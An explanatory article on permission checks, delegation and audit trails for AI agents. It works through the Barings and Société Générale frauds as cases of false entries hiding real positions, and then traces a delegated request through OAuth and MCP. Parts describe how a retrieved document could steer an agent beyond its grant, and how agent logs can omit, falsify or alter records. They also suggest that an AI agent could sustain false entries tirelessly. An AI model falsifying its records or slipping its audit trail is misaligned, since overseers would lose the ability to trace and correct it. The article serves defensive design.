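# Audit trails and permission checks for AI agents acting on someone's behalf

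## Delegation, permission checks and audit trails: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software, driven by a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools on behalf of a person or an organisation. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a database query, a mail client or a payment service. Companies and individuals now give agents credentials for these tools so that the agents can read files, change systems and spend money without a person performing each step. A permission check determines, before an action takes effect, whether a particular actor may perform it on a particular resource at that time. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can later reconstruct who did what, for whom and with what authority. Engineers and accountants developed both ideas decades before AI agents existed, for employees and for programs whose behaviour someone had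 specified in advance.

In one example of delegation, a manager asks her assistant, an AI agent, to prepare a report from approved company records and send it to a client. The assistant fetches the records, drafts the report, has a second agent review it, and sends the result to Alice, the client's contact. It can process the records on the company's own machines or upload them to a hosted analysis service, which would disclose them to another firm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses nearly the same example.

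### Acting for someone else

The principal is the party on whose behalf the agent acts, here the manager and, through her, the company. Security writers often use the word more widely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, "thus the unit of accountability", and by that definition the assistant could be a principal too. The difference matters if the report reaches the wrong client, because the company then needs attribution, which means establishing both which software sent the report and whose instruction the software was carrying out.

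Delegation means giving the agent part of the principal's authority, under stated limits. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) model it on contract law, where a delegator hands a duty to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee, the party entitled to the performance. Here the manager is the delegator, the assistant is the delegate and, if the company owes the report to the client, the client is the obligee. Ibrahim and Li want each agent to have its own identity instead of impersonating the user, so that a system can tell the manager's email from the assistant's. They also want authority to narrow at every step down a chain. When the assistant hands the draft to the reviewing agent, the reviewer needs to read the draft but not the records behind it.

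### The check before the act

Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* describes the usual arrangement, in which a small piece of software called a guard sits between incoming requests and the resource it protects. The guard checks who made the request (authentication) and whether that party may perform this operation on this object (authorization). It then logs its decision so that an auditor can later work out what happened and why. Lampson calls authentication, authorization and auditing the gold standard of security because all three begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold.

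In the example, the mail service authenticates the assistant by checking a credential, typically an access token sent with the request. A genuine credential does not establish that this report may go to this recipient. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission at one step does not carry over to the next. Reading a record, disclosing it to the hosted service, sharing the draft with the reviewer and sending the report outside the company each need a separate decision. The manager may want to give the last of these her approval, meaning her explicit consent to that one message.

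Most thinking about permission checks still follows two of the eight design principles in the opening part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", so the assistant gets the approved records and not the whole database. The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also helps with audits, because investigators have fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

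Complete mediation is the rule that a system must check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Its designers should also distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in between. For example, if a guard clears the assistant to read the records at nine o'clock and the assistant relies on that check to read them at noon, it may no longer have the right to do so.

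On defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder add that a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut somebody out, and that person complains. A mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let somebody in, and may never be noticed in normal use. Lampson sees the same imbalance in whole organisations, where too little access stops people working and so gets attention at once, while too much goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack.

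### Segregation of duties

These checks do little to stop an actor who properly holds a permission and misuses it, so accountants use a separate control for that. The US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), tells managers to divide up the work of authorizing a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it and handling the assets, "so that no one individual controls all key aspects of a transaction or event". Saltzer and Schroeder's *Basic Principles of Information Protection* describes a similar principle called separation of privilege. If a lock needs two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, and different people or programs hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

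For the report, the rule means that the assistant should not approve its own draft, and that evidence of delivery should come from another source. GAO acknowledges that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because employees may collude. Agents can undermine the check without colluding, and how far two agents count as separate parties depends on what they share. If the assistant and the reviewing agent run on the same model and read the same misleading document, they can make the same mistake, and the review then adds very little.

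### Exposure

Exposure is the loss or harm an organisation could suffer from the positions, permissions or commitments it actually has. It can differ a good deal from what you would expect from the organisation's paperwork.

Zhou and Zhang give an example that fits the report exactly. The manager permits the assistant to send one summary to Alice, and the company's policy file records the content and the recipient correctly. But when the system issues the credential, it reduces all this to a general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential, quite correctly, and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that has failed as

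$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

where $P$ is the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and rules that implement it, $\mathcal{E}$ the effects that those controls allow, and $\alpha$ a translation of the effects into the policy's own terms. $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, whatever the controls allow must fall within what the principal approved.

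Even if the assistant never writes to Bob, the company is exposed as long as it could, and the log won't show this. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluators to examine which unauthorized effects remain enabled as well as what an agent did. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* asks whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Checking the file's access list is not enough, because O'Hara might be able to change the list, or change who may change it. Similarly, if an agent can issue itself new credentials, its exposure includes whatever those credentials would open.

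### From a log to an audit trail

A permission check is what GAO calls a preventive control, designed to stop an unwanted event before it occurs. An audit trail supports detective controls, which find the event afterwards. The value of detective controls depends on how soon someone corrects the result.

A log is a stored list of events written by a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. It requires more of an *audit trail*, which must be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the whole sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its results.

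Suppose the assistant's log contains a line for a message to Alice at 14:02. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of the records that agent systems keep, lists what such a tool history may leave out: which request authorized the recipient, which company policy permitted the message, whether it contained private data, and who can retract it. According to the paper, these gaps are common because the traces are meant to help developers reproduce failures and evaluators score tasks, and they can be complete for those purposes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which serves a developer who is debugging, from an audit record, which has to serve an auditor or regulator who may arrive long afterwards and see only part of the system.

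*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) recommends recording the instruction behind the action, the scope and duration of the authority, the inputs and outputs of each tool, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, and the policy decision, including the rule that matched and any approval. For the message to Alice, the trail would show, in order, the manager's request, the grant that names Alice, the approval of that version of the draft, and the delivery.

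Companies should not simply keep everything, because a full log can hold retrieved personal data and the contents of credentials, which, as Surapani and colleagues point out, makes it a high-value target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for an agent's actions to remain reconstructible and verifiable "by authorised parties". When several agents or firms are involved, it makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

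### Four ways a record fails

An audit trail can have every field filled in and still mislead. The simplest failure is that nobody recorded the event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log contains three emails while an independent mail gateway shows four. An auditor cannot find the missing email by studying the agent's log alone. Finding it requires a service-side record, made by the system where the action took effect, and reconciliation, which means comparing the two sets of records. The comparison has to run from gateway to log to find omissions, and from log to gateway to find entries for messages that were never sent. If the auditor also holds a complete list of grants that the audited party cannot alter, a message with no matching grant disproves the claim that the agent stayed within its authority. These checks all depend on a second record,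 which many agent actions do not produce by default.

An entry can also be false when made. The model in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that an agent's log never contains an action the agent did not take, which is optimistic in practice. The assistant might log that the reviewer approved the draft when the reviewer had not. Segregation of duties guards against this, since the approval should be entered from the reviewer's side. Reconciling the log with another record also helps, provided that record is independent. If the review system copies its status from the assistant, the false entry will appear in both records and reconciliation will not catch it.

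Records can also be altered after they are made. An intruder, or an agent with write access to its own log, could delete the line about Bob. Surapani and colleagues recommend storage that only accepts additions, and hash chains, which link entries so that later changes can be detected. Logs in which changes can be detected are called tamper-evident. Surapani and colleagues also report that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. Tamper-evidence is useful but easy to overrate, because a tamper-evident log can still contain false entries or omit actions that no one recorded.

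Finally, the record may name the wrong party. If the assistant uses the manager's credential, the mail service will list her as the sender, even though the time, recipient and content will be right. The same problem arises when employees share an account. The control is to have each agent authenticate with its own identity and to record the delegation behind each call. This protects the manager from blame for what the assistant did and stops her from blaming the assistant for a message she sent herself.

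### Why agents are hard to authorize

In conventional software, programmers specify in the code which component calls which. An agent decides its steps as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material. Zhou and Zhang trace three difficulties to this way of working.

One is that the plan is often incomplete when the principal grants authority. The manager names a goal, and the assistant may learn which records it needs only after reading some of them. That complicates least privilege. If the assistant settles on the hosted analysis service, every permission it requests may be indispensable to that plan, although local processing would have produced an adequate report with less disclosure. A manager who sees only the hosted plan will approve more than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for a plan $\pi$ such that

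$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g), \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Here $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to at least quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions that plan $\pi$ needs, and $G$ is the set of permissions the agent already holds. The agent should ask for more permissions, propose a reduced result or seek clarification only if the search finds no plan. The formula does not rank the plans that pass. One plan may need sensitive local files and another may need to disclose information to an outside firm, and which is worse depends on the company's policy.

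Another difficulty is that information the agent reads can influence its decisions without giving it any authority. If a trusted company directory lists Alice as the client's contact, the assistant is right to rely on it, because the grant already covers that contact. A retrieved document might also ask for a copy to be sent to Bob. A language model receives both as text in the same context, but following the document's request would widen the grant, which only someone entitled to widen it can do. Restricting the form of a message does not help, because even a yes-or-no answer about whether a draft is approved for release can decide whether confidential data leaves the company. The system therefore has to check whether the source had the right to give that answer.

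Delayed or parallel work can also outlast its approval. The reviewing agent might carry on after the assistant has changed the plan, or a message might wait in a queue while the client replaces Alice. Saltzer and Schroeder raised a version of this problem in 1975, when they asked what should happen if an owner revokes access to a file that someone is using. With agents, there are more places where old authority can persist. Withdrawing the assistant's access to the records blocks future reads but doesn't delete the copies it has already made. If the mail service times out, cancelling the grant prevents a second attempt, but the company still has to check with the service whether the first one went through. Revoking the assistant's permissions also can't retrieve a report that the client has already received.

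## Barings and Société Générale: how false entries hid real trading positions

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses that Nick Leeson had run up at its Singapore subsidiary. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on positions that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in its equity derivatives division, had no permission to hold. Both employees had what firms now give AI agents: valid credentials, authority to commit the firm's money within limits, and write access to the systems that recorded what they did. Both falsified those records, and the banks' controls kept relying on them while the positions grew.

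Both men traded futures, contracts that commit the holder to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. A trader who has bought futures is long and gains if the price rises, and one who has sold them is short and gains if it falls. The trader puts down only a deposit, the initial margin, so a bank can hold futures with a nominal value (the full value of whatever they cover) many times larger than the cash it has put down. The clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, then calls for more cash each day the position loses money, whatever the bank's books show.

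### Barings and account 88888

Leeson hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. Treasury Today describes it as an obscure error account, which a trading firm uses to hold mistaken trades until they are resolved. The managers who received information about it were not the ones who saw the main account, and Leeson altered the software so that nobody in London could see what he was doing in it. The Singapore exchange, SIMEX, treated 88888 as a customer account. Nobody relying on either description would have expected the account to hold a large bet with Barings' own money.

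Leeson could keep this up because he ran settlement as well as trading. Settlement staff confirm trades, move the money and compare the bank's books with the exchange's, and segregation of duties exists largely to keep traders from doing that work. The Independent, quoting from documents on the collapse, reported that Leeson had given his staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the 88888 paperwork and hand him the other. He disguised the size of the position by netting one client's trades against another's. He also gave false information to Barings' outside auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, and fed it into SIMEX's accounting system, so even the exchange's records were not fully independent of him.

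Leeson could not fake the margin payments, however, because SIMEX required cash, which had to come from London. He told head office that he needed it for contracts he had bought on behalf of clients, and according to Treasury Today his bosses sent it without further question. If the contracts belonged to clients, the clients owed Barings the money, so London could easily have tested his explanation by asking who they were and when they would pay.

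SIMEX, the exchange, noticed a problem before Barings did. The Independent reported that on 5 January 1995 SIMEX asked Barings' futures operation about a $100 million discrepancy in the margin payments on account 88888. It did not get a proper explanation, and on 11 January a senior official wrote to Simon Jones, the chief operating officer for Asia. Hawes, a Barings executive worried about the unreconciled position in Singapore, decided to visit on 6 February. By about then the head of the Singapore office had accepted that someone else should take over settlement from Leeson. Leeson fled on 23 February.

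Administrators took control of Barings three days later, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Published accounts differ on the loss because the positions were still open. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* gives £827 million on 27 February and £927 million after the last positions closed. The Bank of England had tried to organise a rescue. The false records that had hidden the exposure from Barings also kept possible rescuers from measuring it, and nobody would put up the money without knowing how much more the open positions might lose.

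The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*, came out in July 1995. Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the causes it gave included Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995). A separate report for the Singapore government said SIMEX could have picked up signs of irregularity itself, according to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*. Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore to deceiving the bank's auditors and cheating the exchange. His offences included forging documents, and the court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison, according to Caproasia (2015).

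### Why the limit on net risk showed nothing at Société Générale

Kerviel's desk sold turbo warrants, options that lapse if the price of a share or index reaches a set barrier. When the desk sold one, it bought the underlying asset as a hedge, so that gains on one side would roughly offset losses on the other. Kerviel also bought rival banks' turbos and hedged those with futures. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), an early account by a committee of the bank's directors, explains that traders in such jobs could bet on the market's direction only with small residual amounts, for short periods and within strict limits. Kerviel's whole desk had a net position limit of €125 million.

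*Mission Green* (2008), a report by Société Générale's internal inspectors, reconstructs the positions Jérôme Kerviel actually held. He began in July 2005 with about €10 million of Allianz shares. By 24 January 2007 he was short €850 million of futures on the DAX, the main German share index. His short position grew to about €5.5 billion by the end of March and more than €30 billion in July. He closed that position, built another of about the same size by the end of October, and finished the year with no index position and a hidden profit of €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bought index futures worth €49 billion, nearly 400 times his desk's limit.

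He kept the reported figure under the limit by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction. Suppose, in round numbers, that a trader really holds a long position $R$ of €50 billion and enters a fictitious short position $F$ of the same size. If the market then moves by a fraction $r$,

$$\text{reported result} = r(R+F), \qquad \text{actual result} = rR$$

With $R = +50$ billion, $F = -50$ billion and $r = -0.01$, the system shows a net position of zero and no profit or loss, but the bank has lost €500 million. Even a fall of 0.25% would cost the bank €125 million, as much as the entire net position that the limit allowed.

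A net limit is a sensible rule for a desk that hedges, since a hedged position is less risky than its size suggests. But the calculation is valid only if the trades on both sides are real. Kerviel's manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, and the inspectors found that he did this part of his job satisfactorily.

Gross exposure adds the two sides together instead of letting them cancel, which gives €100 billion in the example. This overstates the true exposure because half of it is fictitious, but such a large total would be very hard to explain. The desk's genuine business in rival turbos from July 2007 to the end of the year called for hedges with a total nominal value of only €916 million. Société Générale's *Report of the Board of Directors to the General Shareholders Meeting* (2008) lists control of nominal value among the checks the bank lacked, and puts limits on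 nominal value first among the remedies.

Honest arbitrage can involve large nominal amounts for a small profit, so a bank has to set its gross limits high or accept many false alarms. A limit on each trader would also miss a large combined position spread across several traders. The same problem arises when many agents share a spending limit.

Kerviel also had to hide his gains. The inspectors found 947 fictitious offsetting trades, which concealed both the risk and the paper profit on open positions. Once he closed a position, the profit became real money, so he hid it by entering pairs of fictitious trades for the same quantity at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The pair left no net position but put a false loss of €22.7 million in the books. The inspectors counted 115 transactions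 of this type.

The books also contained false provisions at least nine times. Provisions are adjustments meant to correct small errors in the valuation model. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter them, but the software also let traders do it, like the mail credential in Zhou and Zhang's example that allowed sending to anyone. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month. One false provision of almost €1.5 billion was entered on 10 January 2008 and removed on 18 January.

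### Trades that nobody had to confirm

A fictitious trade has no other party. Banks usually discover this through confirmation, in which the other party to a trade sends its own statement of the terms. Kerviel chose kinds of trade for which confirmation was not yet due or not required.

Some of Kerviel's fake trades had a start date far in the future, and by market custom the parties confirm such trades only a few days before that date. Others named ClickOptions, a subsidiary that Société Générale owned outright. The bank did not ask for confirmation of internal trades and compared its books with the subsidiary's only once a month. Many more named a placeholder such as "pending", which staff legitimately used while a new client was waiting to be entered in the database. In 358 of the 947 cases the counterparty field was blank, although a few of those may have been honest mistakes. Kerviel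 cancelled each trade before the relevant check and entered another.

The bank's risk figures included the placeholder trades immediately, but the trades never reached the accounting system. In effect, the bank treated Kerviel's positions as hedged before any outside party had confirmed the hedges. It also had no control over cancelled trades, so nobody could notice that hundreds of his hedges had been cancelled without settling.

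Société Générale's inspectors thought that maintaining the false entries must have been a major workload for Jérôme Kerviel on top of his real job. That workload put a practical limit on the fraud, but an AI agent with the same access could replace expiring entries all day without getting tired or falling behind.

### How staff closed 74 alerts

The inspectors searched for every email exchange in which a control department had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's transactions. They found 74, starting in June 2006. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link.

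| What staff were checking | Alerts | How they usually dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk against limits | 25 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, told Kerviel and his manager, and waited for the figure to return to normal |
| Front office results against the accounts | 13 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and corrections, including improbable ones |
| Front office trades against back office records | 10 | Followed the procedure without testing his answers |
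| Large movements in the accounts | 7 | Checked that management data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | Followed the procedure without testing his answers |
| The bank's books against those of ClickOptions | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement, brokerage fees, counterparty risk and other checks | 8 | Mostly accepted a correction or cancellation; one alert led to the discovery |

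Between May and July 2007, staff found some anomalies glaring enough to justify a call to the supposed counterparty. In May, they found a trade that matured on a Saturday. In June, the comparison with ClickOptions showed differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. In July, they found a trade with a nominal value of €7 billion booked to a placeholder.

The staff generally asked Kerviel instead. Their job was to clear the discrepancy, and he quickly cancelled or changed the trade. The two sets of figures then agreed, and the procedure was complete. But a cancellation is exactly what one would expect if the trade had never existed. If a control counts an alert as resolved when the discrepancy disappears, anyone who can delete the evidence can close the alert.

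He also varied the trades, so that each problem tended to land with a different team. The ten alerts about placeholder counterparties and missing broker names went to one office and the ClickOptions differences to another. Staff weren't required to tell their superiors about large anomalies unless a procedure said so, and usually they didn't. The few reports that did reach superiors made no difference. In April and May 2007 the middle office, which supported the traders and checked their results, told two of the managers above Kerviel that his explanations of certain anomalies didn't make sense, but neither manager reacted.

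At least once, Kerviel's explanation reached the checkers through someone else. In July 2007 the middle office questioned a trading assistant who belonged to the operations division and was supposed to provide a first check on Kerviel. The assistant asked Kerviel for the answer and passed it on unchanged, which made it look like the view of an independent department. The assistant had also entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected the assistant of collusion but could not question him during the criminal investigation, and Kerviel later stood trial alone.

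When staff asked Kerviel for documents, he produced seven forged emails, most of which appeared to come from outside counterparties and gave details of a trade. Inspectors later searched the bank's email archive and found no record of any of them arriving from the supposed senders on the dates shown. The staff who received the forgeries could have requested the same search, but they accepted copies from the person they were questioning instead of checking the record kept by the bank's own email system.

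The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. That standard is generous, since someone can follow a procedure perfectly and still accept an answer that makes no sense. But the staff were also badly overstretched. The desk's transaction volumes doubled in a year, and the middle office was understaffed throughout 2007. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which reviewed the controls for the bank, found a "mismatch" between the control departments' resources and the traders' activity, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*.

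### The outside records

Kerviel's futures trades were real trades on an exchange, so accurate records of them existed outside his control. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex sent Société Générale two letters of inquiry about his trading. In one question, Eurex mentioned that he had bought 6,000 DAX contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. His manager did not react. The bank's compliance department got an explanation from Kerviel and, to verify it, passed it to the same manager. The bank did not properly answer some of Eurex's questions. In its second reply, on 10 December, it offered a conference call, which Eurex did not take up.

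FIMAT, a brokerage subsidiary, cleared the bank's trades on Eurex and sent a daily statement of the deposits due on each account. One account, SF 581, served only the operational centre that Kerviel used. From April 2007, his trading accounted for an average of a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division owed FIMAT in Frankfurt, and for as much as 60% in early November. Anyone who read the entry for SF 581 and knew whose account it was could have worked out the size of his positions.

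The office that received the statement was responsible for finding enough securities to cover the total. Its staff did not analyse individual accounts and did not know that SF 581 was Kerviel's. A monthly spreadsheet also broke down the cost of the deposits by centre, but it went only to an executive five levels above Kerviel, and not to his two closest managers, who might have understood it. In the first 18 days of January 2008, the back office made five cash top-ups of more than €500 million to meet the deposits, compared with one in all of 2007, but no rule set a threshold for raising the alarm.

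Margin calls were less informative. The €500 million in the worked example would leave the bank, but Société Générale made a single daily payment to each clearing house covering all its traders. The inspectors found no clear correlation between those payments and Kerviel's gains and losses for the period before mid-January 2008.

Kerviel's manager received the cash balance of Kerviel's centre every morning, and at the end of December 2007 it showed a surplus of €1.3 billion. A centre doing similar work in German turbos had run an average deficit of €110 million that year. Some other centres on the floor carried balances as large as Kerviel's, so the surplus looked odd only to someone who knew what Kerviel was supposed to be trading.

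The back office did run one reconciliation with an outside party, comparing what the clearing broker claimed with what the bank's accounting system had calculated. It mostly worked as intended. Only one of the 74 alerts was a discrepancy of this type, because the futures were real and the accounting system had recorded them. The false hedges were in the front office system, which supplied the risk figures, and this reconciliation did not cover that system. Staff repeatedly found differences between the front office system and the accounts, but they settled them by asking Kerviel.

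After the fraud came out, Société Générale's inspectors compared the position in the front office system for each type of futures contract with the position recorded by the depositary, the outside firm holding it. For 18 January 2008, this exposed 24 fictitious trades. For 31 December 2007, the same test found nothing wrong because Kerviel had by then moved his false entries into forwards, which are private contracts with no exchange behind them. The inspectors found eight of these false forwards by checking for confirmations and finding none. By May 2008, they still could not reconcile the share positions because the bank's inventory already contained too many unexplained differences.

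### Eight cancelled trades and a telephone call

Those eight forwards led to Kerviel's discovery. They had a nominal value of about €40 billion and created a false loss of nearly €1.5 billion, which cancelled out the hidden profit for 2007. At the end of December they listed ClickOptions as the counterparty. Because ClickOptions was part of the Société Générale group, the trades did not appear in the daily report on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a trade will fail to pay. On 2 January Kerviel asked to change the counterparty to an outside broker. On 7 January the trades appeared in the report with a risk so large that staff assumed it was a mistake.

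An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. On 9 January he said he had cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared on the 10th, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

By then, though, the accounting department had its own copy of the data, which the back office had sent on 8 January so that it could calculate how much capital the bank needed. Kerviel could cancel a trade in the live system, but he could not remove it from that copy. When the accountants ran the calculation on 15 January, the eight forwards produced an enormous figure, which led to further questions.

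For three days, many of the answers still came from Kerviel. The middle office assured the accountants that it had received confirmations, but these were forgeries he had supplied. After learning that the problem was the broker's lack of a collateral agreement, he said on 17 January that the true counterparty was a different bank. The next day he produced a forged email from that bank. That evening a manager who knew someone there suggested phoning that contact on Saturday, and the call established that the trade did not exist.

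The bank found the full position on 20 January and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. The published loss of €4.9 billion is that figure minus the previous year's hidden profit of €1.5 billion. The telephone call was an ordinary outside confirmation, and it worked because the manager chose the contact himself. A confirmation that comes through the person under suspicion, or through an address that person provides, is no more reliable than his own statement.

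Société Générale's directors ordered limits on nominal value, stronger confirmation of internal and deferred trades, checks on cancellations and better handling of alerts. They expected the programme to occupy nearly 200 people and cost more than €100 million over two years.

### Whether his superiors knew

According to Mediapart, Kerviel admitted entering fictitious positions but insisted from the start that his superiors were well aware of what he was doing. They denied it. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that neither his managers nor his colleagues knew how he hid his real positions or how large they were.

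A fair amount of evidence suggests that Jérôme Kerviel's superiors at Société Générale should have known something. His first manager let him take directional positions within the day, which were not part of his job. In 2005 the same manager reprimanded him for leaving about €10 million of Allianz shares unhedged overnight. When that manager left in January 2007, nobody replaced him for two and a half months, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading centre. His next manager had no trading experience and did not consult the database that listed each day's trades.

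Kerviel's declared earnings rose sixfold to €43 million in 2007, which was 59% of his desk's total. He claimed to have made €25 million by trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors could trace only about €3 million of that to his legitimate business. A more senior manager heard in July 2007 about two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's centre and accepted his explanation. The same manager brought up four times that Kerviel was reluctant to take holidays, but did not make him take one. Banks like traders to take holidays because a stand-in then has to answer questions about their positions. Software has no direct equivalent of this control, but a firm could suspend an AI agent for a week and see which of its entries stopped making sense.

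Kerviel's concealment counts against his account, since he would have had less need to invent hedges if his managers had approved the positions. But it is not conclusive, because most of the forged emails went to people in control departments, who could have been unaware of the positions even if his managers knew. Mediapart describes a report that treated the growing number of alerts in 2007 as a reason to doubt his direct superior's denial.

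Société Générale's inspectors worked for the bank whose managers they were judging. They could not interview Kerviel's first manager, who had left, and they did not review every recorded call and mailbox. The Barings inquiry drew a similar objection. It was chaired by the Governor of the Bank of England, and *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* accuses it of refusing to criticise the Bank for its own failures as a supervisor. According to The Independent, the inquiry could not rule out that Leeson had acted with others.

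A Paris court rejected Kerviel's defence in 2010. It convicted him of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2014 but overturned the damages because the lower courts had not taken the bank's own failings into account. In 2016 the appeal court in Versailles set the damages at €1 million.

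## One delegated request through OAuth and the Model Context Protocol

At Barings and Société Générale, investigators had to work out what a trader had done. When an AI agent works through a person's account, investigators may also have to work out whether the person or the agent acted. OAuth, a family of internet standards, offers a way to distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. It lets someone give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, builds its permission checks on OAuth. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

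Suppose the manager asks her assistant to fetch the third-quarter board deck from the company's file store. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces almost the same request under the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP. The file store is an MCP server at files.example.com that holds the documents and decides whether to allow each request. A separate authorization server, login.example.com, signs the manager in, asks for her consent and issues the access token. The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), sets the rules for the assistant and both servers.

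### Finding the right login page

The assistant has never used the file store, so it sends its first request without a token. The file store refuses the request with the standard web error 401. Its response should name the scope the request needs, here `files:read`, and it gives the address of a short document about the file store. That document lists the authorization servers whose tokens the file store accepts. The assistant picks login.example.com and fetches a second document, which gives the addresses for signing in and collecting a token.

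Ordinary code can do all of this by following published addresses. Dissanayaka says one reason for the procedure is that the language model might take the login page's address from a malicious email if it had to find the page itself.

Next, the assistant has to identify itself. Under the newest method, its identifier is a web address where the authorization server finds a description of the program. This works without any earlier arrangement between the two, but the address identifies the program in general, not the copy running on the manager's computer.

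For desktop software, even that much is uncertain. Desktop programs often receive the authorization server's reply at `localhost`, an address that means "this same computer". Another program on the manager's machine could present the assistant's identifier and receive the reply there. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that the method cannot prevent this by itself, and recommends extra warnings on the consent screen. If the manager approves the request despite the warnings, the file store's log will name her trusted assistant as the program that read the file.

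### Consent and the issue of the token

Before it opens the manager's browser, the assistant generates a random secret $v$ and computes

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(v)$$

which is a fingerprint of $v$ from which nobody can feasibly recover $v$ itself. It sends $c$ to the authorization server along with the scope it wants and a `resource` parameter that names the file store. The manager signs in on the authorization server's own page and agrees to the request. The server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges the code and $v$ for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it without $v$, and the assistant never sees the manager's password. Engineers call this exchange PKCE, and MCP requires it.

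MCP also guards against mix-up attacks. An assistant may use several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the assistant into sending it a code issued by an honest server. To prevent this, the assistant records which server it expects a reply from and checks that against the issuer named in the reply before sending the code anywhere. However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers identify themselves in their replies. If a reply names no issuer and the server doesn't advertise that it includes one, the assistant continues without the check. A future revision should close this gap by making the issuer's name compulsory.

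The manager asked for one document, but the consent screen listed `files:read`, which covers every file she can open. The request could have been broader, because the specification has the assistant request every scope in the file store's published list if the store's first refusal does not specify a scope. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but nothing in the flow enforces this.

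NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post on agents and identity, points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows narrower grants. With it, the assistant could ask for permission to read only `board/q3-deck`, provided that the company's servers support the extension and someone has defined the format of such a request for files.

### What the token contains

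MCP does not fix the format of the token. Many companies use a JSON Web Token, a set of named fields (claims) with a digital signature. A token for this request might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "manager-1042",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "iat": 1791190800,
  "exp": 1791191400,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "act": { "sub": "report-assistant" }
}
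```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorization server, and the subject (`sub`) is the manager. The audience (`aud`) is the one server that should accept the token. The two long numbers are times in seconds that make this token valid for ten minutes from 09:00 UTC on 5 October 2026.

The `act` (actor) claim comes from RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for exchanging one OAuth token for another. It identifies the party using the subject's authority. RFC 8693 calls this arrangement delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the token carries only the manager's identity and the service cannot tell the assistant from her. MCP does not require the `act` claim, so a company that wants it has to set up its authorization server to add it.

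Suppose the assistant opens the deck just after nine. The file store's log might contain the first of these lines if the token has no `act` claim, and the second if it has one:

```
09:02:14  user=manager-1042  read board/q3-deck  allowed
09:02:14  user=manager-1042  actor=report-assistant  read board/q3-deck  allowed
```

FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* lists three possible explanations for a record like the first one: the employee opened the file herself, an agent opened it for her, or an agent reached it by an unexpected route. The second line shows that the assistant made the request, as long as the authorization server identified it correctly. Neither line shows whether the route was unexpected, because neither includes what the manager asked for.

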